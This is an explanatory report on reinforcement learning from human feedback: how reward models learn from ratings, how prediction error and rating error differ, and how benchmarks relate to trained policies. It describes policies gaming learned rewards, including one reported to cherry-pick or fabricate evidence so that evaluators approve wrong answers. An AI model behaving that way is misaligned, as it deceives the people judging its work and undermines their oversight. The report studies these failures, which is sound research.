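# Learned reward predictions and ground-truth reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

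## What people want, what they rate and what the model predicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each piece of behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn high numbers. A video game's score can serve as this rule, but no comparable rule exists for a good summary or a helpful reply. In RLHF, people therefore rate a sample of the system's outputs, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the predictions serve as the reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 with work on Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI then applied it to language models, and it became a standard step in turning a program that only continues text into an assistant.

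### How the training works

The system being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The reward usually arrives only once the answer is complete, so it is often simpler to treat the whole answer y to a prompt x as one action and write the policy as π(y|x).

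*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a network called the reward model learned to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. In each of the last stage's 256,000 cycles, the language model (the policy) wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

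The quantity that the policy learns to maximise, on average over its own answers, is

r̂(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r̂(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference policy, the language model before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so an answer that the trained policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy has its reward reduced by 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.046.

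Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only the style of a passage.

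The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β )

If one answer scores d more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(d/β). When β is small, modest differences in predicted reward make the policy's answer nearly certain. Real training stops short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a sizeable gap after two million episodes, though longer training mostly closed it.

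### Why a predictor is needed

Reinforcement learning needs scores much faster than people can supply them. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 to 60,000 human choices for their two million episodes, or one for every 33 to 400 episodes. At three minutes per answer, a person would need 12,800 hours, more than six working years, to score InstructGPT's 256,000 answers. Three minutes is the limit that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set for judging answers to reading-comprehension questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

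Forty contractors could have rated every answer in a training run in about two months. But the policy changed after every batch of 512 answers, so training would have stopped about 500 times to wait for ratings, and the next run would have needed the same labour again. Ouyang and colleagues instead trained one reward model and used it for policies of every size.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) also make the general case for a learned reward predictor in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They argue that it is usually impractical for people to give feedback on every interaction. They add that with a learned reward, people need only judge outcomes, and the algorithm works out which earlier actions led to them. The drawback is that the policy is trained almost entirely on predictions of human judgements rather than on the judgements themselves.

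### Three rewards

The **true reward**, r*, is how good a behaviour is by the standard people would endorse if fully informed. Nobody observes it directly. Defining it also requires deciding whose standard counts, a question Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside.

A **rating** is the score or comparison that a person gives. The **rater reward**, r_H, is the reward function that best describes the raters' judgements, including mistaken ones. It summarises a group whose members often disagree. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The rater reward also depends on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers said they really cared about.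 The same contractors could therefore supply two different rater rewards. They also had to guess what each customer wanted, because they had not written the customers' prompts.

The **reward model**, r̂, is the network trained on ratings to predict the rater reward of behaviour nobody has rated.

Other researchers make similar distinctions under other names. Chaudhari and colleagues call the theoretical gold standard an "oracular reward". Wen and colleagues distinguish an oracle reward, a human reward and a proxy for the human reward, and they measured all three in a programming experiment. They measured correctness with a suite of tests, averaging 34 per problem, and collected human verdicts from students who had ten minutes per program. The proxy was a hand-built rule that imitated the students' habits by accepting any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its correlation with the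 students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the students' correlation with each other (0.63), while correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy therefore predicted the students' verdicts better than correctness did, as one should expect of a good predictor of fallible judges.

### Splitting the error

The total error of a reward model on a given answer is r̂ − r*. Adding and subtracting the rater reward splits it:

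r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_H) + (r_H − r*)

The **prediction error** is the reward model's prediction minus the rater reward, and the **rating error** is the rater reward minus the true reward. For every answer, the two add up exactly to the total error, which is the prediction minus the true reward. They can have opposite signs, so removing only one of them can make the total error larger.

Subtracting one reward from another makes sense only if all three lie on a common scale, and human comparisons don't provide one. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) and Lambert's textbook, both titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Practitioners choose the zero by convention.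 Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that example answers written by contractors averaged zero, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs. The unit comes from the raters' inconsistency. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.

Nobody has measured r*, so the common scale is an assumption, and the sizes of the two errors depend on it. The best policy is less sensitive to the scale. Adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one, and multiplying every score by the same number greater than one has the same effect as lowering β. Neither change affects the order of the answers, so it still makes sense to say that raters rank a wrong answer above a right one, even if nobody can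 say by how much they overrate it.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces the prediction error but not the rating error. Leike and colleagues note that, with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough network, the reward model would learn the correct reward function. When the data are ratings, the function it would learn is r_H. Individual slips average out as ratings accumulate, but mistakes that the raters share remain because they are part of what the network is learning to predict.

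Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarize text using 60,000 human labels. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which was not what the researchers wanted, but labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was a fast way to confirm accuracy. Training on another 60,000 labels, collected from the same people in the same way, would presumably have reproduced the same preference more precisely.

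In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues focused on training the raters instead. They gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The training changed r_H itself, but whether it brought r_H closer to the true reward depends on how far one trusts the researchers' judgement, which was the only standard available.

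### An example with three answers

Suppose that a question has three possible answers, with these invented scores on a common scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | True reward r* | Rater reward r_H | Reward model r̂ | Prediction error | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse and correct | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0 |

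A policy that maximises the reward model's score picks the padded answer instead of the correct one. This is a prediction error, because raters would have recognised the padding and given the answer 0.3. If the developers then collect ratings until the reward model matches the raters exactly, the policy switches to the persuasive answer, which is worth nothing. It still doesn't pick the correct answer, but the fault is now a rating error.

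With a KL penalty, the policy still favors the answer with the highest predicted reward but gives the others some probability. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third and β is 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, the padded answer's probability rises to 87%, while the persuasive answer's falls to 12% and the correct answer's to 2%. The average predicted reward rises from 0.70 to 0.87, but the average true reward falls from 0.43 to 0.28. With the perfect reward model, the persuasive answer has a probability of 88% and the average true reward is 0.12, so the better predictor produces a worse policy. This result depends on the numbers chosen here, and the true reward would improve with some others, but nothing in the method rules it out.

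*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general form, with the learned reward as a weighted sum, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious component. Both parts enter the exponent of the trained policy, so training amplifies the spurious part along with the real one. An appendix gives a constructed two-answer example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. Because the formula combines everything spurious in a single term, it does not distinguish errors in predicting the raters' judgments from accurate predictions of the raters' mistakes.

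Both kinds of bad answer have occurred in practice. Wen and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers. Evaluators' approval of its answers to reading questions rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The policy had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or fabricate supporting evidence. As an example of padding, they cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a policy trained against a reward model built from StackExchange votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

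Padding can also result from rating error rather than prediction error. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of their larger policy's advantage over ordinary supervised training in human comparisons. When raters favour length, a reward model that also favours it is predicting their ratings correctly, and the error is in the ratings if the extra length adds nothing of value.

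### The reward model and the critic

Many RLHF systems also train a value function, or critic, which is easy to mistake for the reward model. The reward model scores a complete answer and learns from human comparisons. The critic takes an unfinished answer and predicts the total reward still to come. As Lambert explains, it makes this prediction at every token and learns by regression on the returns the policy later collects. The algorithm makes tokens more likely if they led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if they led to a lower one.

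The critic is easy to confuse with the reward model because Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both initialized it as a copy of the reward model. After that, their roles differ. The critic is trained to predict the reward model's scores minus the KL penalty, so it estimates a quantity that is itself partly an estimate, and no human rating corrects it directly.

In the padded-answer example, ignoring the penalty, suppose the critic forecasts a score of 0.8 halfway through the answer. The reward model then gives the finished answer 0.9, and the algorithm reinforces the padding because the score was slightly higher than expected. The critic was nearly right about r̂, but the answer was worth only 0.3. A critic's accurate forecasts are therefore not evidence that the policy's answers are good. A poor critic mainly makes training slower and less stable, whereas a poor reward model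 changes what the policy is trained to do.

### What "ground truth" means

Authors use "ground truth" for several of these quantities, sometimes within one paper. Ziegler and colleagues write that their queries lack an unambiguous ground truth, meaning a fact about which answer is better, and later use the phrase for the human-written summaries in their dataset. Stiennon and colleagues use it for a human rating. They define their "ground-truth task" as producing the best summaries by their own judgement, and hired labelers stand in for them. Wen and colleagues use correctness as the standard, which is closer to a true reward, although for the reading questions several people working without a time limit decided which answers were correct.

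In this report, ground truth means the true reward, r*, and not people's ratings, even where a method treats those ratings as ground truth. A **gold reward** is a known scoring function that stands in for the true reward in an experiment so that researchers can measure the gap. In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise positive product reviews and simulated a rater who always chose the passage that the classifier scored higher. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, a policy trained on a reward model scored nearly as well on the classifier as one trained on the classifier directly. This result is encouraging about prediction error, but the experiment can't measure rating error because the simulated rater always follows the gold reward.

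## Training a reward model from a small share of rated behaviour

Video games and physics simulators have a built-in ground-truth reward, such as the game's score or a formula for how fast a robot moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid this reward from the policy, trained the policy on people's choices between short video clips, and then used the hidden reward to grade the result. To hide the reward, they blacked out the score display in seven Atari games. They also withheld the signal that a life or a game had ended, because an ending hints that something went wrong.

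### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted score.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
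3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated scores go back to the policy.

The policy keeps training while the raters, who take three to five seconds per pair, do their work. The first comparisons, 500 of the 5,500 in Atari and a quarter of the total for the simulated robots, show a policy that acts at random. After that, ratings arrive at a declining rate, which in Atari has halved by 5 million frames of training. The early ratings give the policy a starting point, and the later ones cover behaviour that the early policy never produced. The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that recent behaviour counts for more.

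The reward model was a small neural network. For Atari, it had four convolutional layers that processed the last four frames and two more layers that turned the result into one number. Christiano and colleagues trained three such networks on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and showed raters the pairs of clips for which the networks' predictions differed most.

### From choices to scores

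A choice between two clips isn't a score, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A network's output can be negative, so one writes each strength as p = exp(r), where r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

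P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For clips, r_A is the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps in clip A.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product, and taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum. With the sign reversed, this is the loss that training minimises:

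loss = − Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores clip A one point above clip B, it predicts a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, chance that a rater prefers A. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so an average difference of 0.04 per step produces this gap. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.73. The gap settles at 1 when 73 raters in 100 choose A, because the gradients then cancel out. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip and pulls the gap towards zero.

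If every rater prefers A to B, raising A's predicted reward further above B's always lowers the loss. Christiano and colleagues limited this gap by penalizing large network weights. For language models, Lambert reports that developers usually train the reward model on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

Raters also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9σ + 0.05. With a gap of 10 points, choosing the lower-scored option then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so a single mistake affects training less.

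### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so the zero point is arbitrary. When raters compare answers to the same prompt, as they do for language models, the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Raising all the scores for one prompt by the same amount, and lowering all the scores for another by the same amount, leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

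Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question at 2 and 1, and two poems at 0 and −1. Adding 5 to both poems' scores doesn't change the loss, so the ratings don't determine whether the better poem scores higher than the better medical answer. That ordering depends on how the network generalises. As noted earlier, such shifts leave the best policy unchanged. But a rule such as "reject any answer that scores below zero", or a comparison of average scores on two different sets of prompts, would rely on information that the raters never gave.

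Liu and colleagues show the same limit in a simplified model, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. Fitting this model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature drops out of the regression if it never differs between the two answers in a rated pair. This is always true of the prompt's topic, and it can also be true of features that the policy later learns to vary.

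In the clip experiments, the two clips generally began from different situations, so the comparisons linked scores across situations and left only a constant per step undetermined. That constant can still matter when the policy controls how long an episode lasts. Adding 0.1 to every step's reward encourages the policy to prolong the episode, and subtracting 0.1 encourages it to end the episode quickly, although raters comparing clips of equal length would make the same choices in both cases. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, to avoid leaking hints about the task. They also shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

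Pooling raters also loses information. The score gap between A and B can be zero either because everyone is indifferent or because half the raters are sure that A is better and half are sure that B is. The model also forces preferences into a single ranking. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If a majority prefers C to A instead, no set of scores can fit the choices.

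### How much behaviour the raters saw

The abstract by Christiano and colleagues exists in two versions, which describe the same experiments but give different figures for the share of the policy's behaviour that was rated. The paper gives "less than 1%", while the conference's website gives "about 0.1%". DeepMind's blog post on the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), also uses the smaller figure. Readers can check both figures against the three cases for which the researchers published the number of comparisons and the amount of training. One of these is the backflip, whose training time comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

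| Experiment | Comparisons | Behaviour shown to raters | Total behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% |
| Robot backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | about 70 hours | 1.1% |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | 65,000 steps | 4 million frames | at least 1.6% |

"Less than 1%" is therefore right for the main Atari experiments and slightly too low for the backflip. None of the three is close to 0.1%. That figure is probably rounded to an order of magnitude, given the saving of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude" in human interaction claimed in the paper's conclusion.

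The share is also a poor measure of how many ratings a task needs, because it depends on how long the policy trains. Training an Atari policy for twice as long with no more ratings would halve the share without improving the reward model. The number of ratings is more informative. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 ratings took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

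### Results against the built-in reward

Christiano and colleagues compared training on the built-in reward, on human choices between clips, and on the choices of a synthetic rater, a program that always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward. With the synthetic rater, as with Ziegler and colleagues' simulated rater, any shortfall in the reward model is prediction error.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 synthetic choices nearly matched training on the built-in reward. Human choices were at best as efficient as synthetic ones and at worst half as efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The raters had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped the robot learn.

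The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic choices, the policy matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. It reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never matched ordinary training. Training on 5,500 human choices worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic choices. The researchers suggest that labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace explain the difference. On Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

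The comparison also somewhat favoured the raters. The robots' standard rewards include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, which a person watching a video can't see. Christiano and colleagues deleted this penalty because it didn't represent what people would prefer. That is reasonable in a test of reward prediction, but it removed a case where the gold reward counted something the raters couldn't see.

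Surprisingly, the robots did slightly better with a reward model trained on 1,400 synthetic choices than with the built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the reward model giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which encouraged the policy earlier. In the conference version, they added that the scale of the rewards or a change to the learning algorithm's settings might also be responsible. In NIPS's published reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one anonymous referee found the explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The published results don't show this, because they measure how well the policy performed. A reward model that gives credit for promising positions in addition to actual points would match the true reward less closely,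 but could still train a better policy.

Something similar happened with human raters in Enduro, a racing game in which a beginner almost never overtakes another car by chance. The raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their feedback outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

The method is meant for tasks with no built-in reward, and the evidence that it works on them is mostly video. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by supplying about 900 choices themselves, in under an hour. OpenAI reports that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

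### When the ratings stop early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic choices throughout. In the most informative test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the gold reward, and policies that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

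The failure came from when the ratings were collected, not from a lack of them. In the Atari version of the test, the reward model had 5,000 comparisons, almost as many as the usual 5,500, and every one agreed with the gold reward, so the failure was purely one of prediction. An untrained Pong player mostly misses the ball, so early clips are likely to contain many lost points and few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad without learning much about scoring. As the policy improves, it reaches long rallies that no rater has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg report that its predictions for these rallies can be too high, which rewards the policy for prolonging them. In the full method, raters would soon have compared clips of these rallies with clips of won points, and their choices would have corrected the predictions.

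The other removals had less consistent effects. On some tasks, choosing pairs on which the three networks disagreed gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. On the robot tasks, getting the same results with single frames instead of clips would have taken far more comparisons. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips saved little human time, because raters needed a while to work out what was happening.

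### Comparisons, scores and direct approval

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people's comparisons were more consistent than their absolute scores. A rater who scores clips has to remember what a 7 meant an hour ago, but can compare two clips just by watching them. However, a comparison provides at most one bit of information, ignoring ties, and doesn't directly show how much better the preferred clip is.

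To test how this choice affects the reward model, the researchers replaced the comparisons with each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though the totals contain strictly more information. The researchers think this is probably because rewards varied widely in scale, which made the totals hard to predict. In Atari, where they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. A program supplied all the labels, so the test doesn't measure how people would score clips. The claim that people compare clips more consistently than they score them is based on the researchers' experience with raters, for which they published no measurements.

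*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an earlier system that learned from direct approval. A trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken an action's later effects into account. When actions come too fast to judge one by one, the system spreads the feedback from each key press across the actions just before it, which in one task were those taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

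Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Other programs reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in their first 100 games or more. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Training on direct approval was fast but led to low final performance, which is consistent with a method that relies on the trainer to look ahead. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to tasks with far more complex inputs.

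In Christiano and colleagues' method, the learning algorithm is supposed to account for later consequences, so raters should judge only what happens in the clip. Contractors had instructions to ignore how the agent got into its situation and to decide only on events they witnessed. The Enduro raters gave the agent credit for approaching a car it had not yet passed, which suggests that people don't neatly separate what happens in a clip from what it may lead to.

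Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later. This drift would distort absolute scores more than comparisons, because a rater who has become stricter would score both clips lower but could still prefer the same one.

### Reward models for language

For language models, developers keep the Bradley-Terry loss but replace the small image network with a pretrained language model. In the usual construction, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the final layer, which predicts the next token, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the common design that Lambert describes, the network processes the prompt and the complete answer, and the new layer takes as input the network's internal state at the last token. This state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter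 LLaMA model, and the score is their weighted sum. Training adjusts the whole network, including the new layer. Raters compare two complete answers to one prompt, and the reward model gives each answer one score, whereas the Atari version scored every step.

The number of ratings needed depends on the task. For Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 choices were enough for continuing text in a particular style, while summarising took 60,000, according to OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*. Ranking several answers at once yields more comparisons for the same labour. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 ranked prompts held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of separate choices.

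Liu and colleagues describe a standard sequence for language models in which developers finish the reward model first and then train the policy against it. This is close to the arrangement that produced the endless Pong rallies, but it is less dangerous here for two reasons. The rated answers come from a model that already writes competent text, so they resemble the trained policy's answers more than a random Pong player's clips resemble a good player's. The KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Developers can still collect new ratings on the improved policy's answers and retrain the reward model, but raters no longer judge the policy's behaviour while it is learning.

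Pretraining matters most when ratings are few. The Atari reward model had to learn both what was on the screen and which events were good from the comparisons alone. A pretrained language model already represents much of what a text is about and how it is written, so it mainly has to learn from the ratings which of these features matter and by how much. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 represents a text as 1,280 numbers, so 5,000 choices provide about four for each weight in the new layer, though they would be far too few to learn English from.

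There is little direct evidence for the size of this benefit. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that predicting human preferences from what an agent had already learned in its environment reduced the amount of data the predictor needed. It left to future work both testing in more complex environments and training an agent on the resulting predictor.

Pretraining also can't resolve ambiguity in the ratings. If the better answer was the longer one in every rated pair, a preference for quality and a preference for length both fit the data perfectly. A pretrained network can represent either, and if it learns to prefer length, it will give too much reward to long, bad answers.

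## How well reward models judge what nobody has rated

Developers can test a reward model in three ways, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. The simplest is to hold back some of the rated pairs from training and count how often the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. This held-out accuracy covers the same kinds of prompts and answers as the training data. The second is to use a benchmark, which measures accuracy on new prompts or on answers from other language models. The third is to train a policy on the reward model's scores and see whether the policy improves. This takes the most compute, but it is the only test of the reward model in its intended use.

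Raters disagree, so even a perfect predictor of their choices would score well below 100% on held-out pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If raters choose independently and agree at that rate, a predictor that always sides with the majority matches 73% of individual choices when the disagreement is concentrated in some pairs and 84% when it is spread evenly across all of them.

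The ordinary reward model used as the baseline in *ODIN* (2024) did fairly well by that standard, ranking 70.1% of held-out pairs correctly in OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations. But raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of those pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have been almost as accurate.

### Why low average error is not enough

Answers that are rare in the rated data have little effect on held-out accuracy. Training can make those answers common if the reward model overrates them, as happened with the endless Pong rallies.

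An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the policy writes three kinds of answer to a question, and that the raters judge all of them correctly, so any error is prediction error:

| Kind of answer | Share of the reference policy's answers | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mediocre | 49.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Empty but well formatted | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 |

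On the reference policy's answers, the reward model's average error is only 0.001, and it correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs that contain two different kinds of answer. Yet a policy that simply maximises the predicted reward writes only empty answers, and its true reward falls from a starting average of 0.60 to 0.

Whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on its weight, β. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives sound answers 97% of the time and its average true reward rises to 0.78. With β at 0.02, it gives empty answers 98% of the time and the average falls to 0.02. Held-out accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which value of β is safe.

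Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers without training the policy. It is less exposed to rare errors when n is small. A batch of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing an empty one, so the average true reward is 0.79. The chance rises to 63% in a batch of 1,000.

Regret is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward a policy gets. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret. With a single prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, this can happen for any error limit ε above zero. If a worthless answer has a probability below ε in the data, the reward model can overrate it by a full point and still have an average error below ε. A policy that maximises the predicted reward then chooses the worthless answer, and its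 regret equals the best answer's true reward.

Suppose every possible answer has a probability of at least p in the data, and the reward model's average error on that data is ε. Its errors on the truly best answer and on the answer it scores highest then add up to at most ε/p, and the regret from choosing its highest-scored answer can't exceed that sum. This guarantee is worthless for language because a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ even if the policy gives each token a probability of 1/2. The average error would have to be even smaller than that for the bound to be useful.

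This worst-case argument shows that an accurate reward model can ruin a policy, but not how often this happens. Errors on rare answers may be small in practice, and checking this requires training runs.

### What benchmarks predict

*RewardBench* (2024) set the pattern for later benchmarks. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. The benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer higher. It includes queries chosen to differ from those in the usual training data.

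Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked such scores against trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven domains use 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The other five use questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming. For each of these 2,555 questions, the benchmark contains 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model has to distinguish correct from incorrect answers written in a similar style.

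The researchers took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and these scores determined which answers counted as chosen and rejected. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama on the resulting pairs and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

The best reward model raised Llama's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original. One of these four was by far the largest reward model in the test, with 340 billion parameters.

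RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Accuracy on individual Arena votes was the best predictor, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. Another measure, which tests whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the same order as the voters, gives higher scores but had almost no predictive value. One reward model achieved a rank correlation of 0.93 on it while agreeing with only 67% of individual votes.

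With this many metrics and domains and only nine reward models, a few high correlations would turn up by chance. The votes used to grade the policies came from the same website as the votes in the benchmark, so the experiment shows how well one set of votes predicts the other. It measures success by the rater reward of Arena's users, so a policy that learned to flatter them would also score well.

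Frick and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. The reward model never scored the new answers the policy wrote during training, so the policy had less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors. They acknowledge that methods which score new answers throughout training may need different qualities in a reward model.

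Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% come from real chatbot conversations and had not appeared in other tests. In five domains, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In the sixth, each question has several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", and the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

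Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. The highest-scoring model at publication, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at judging whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

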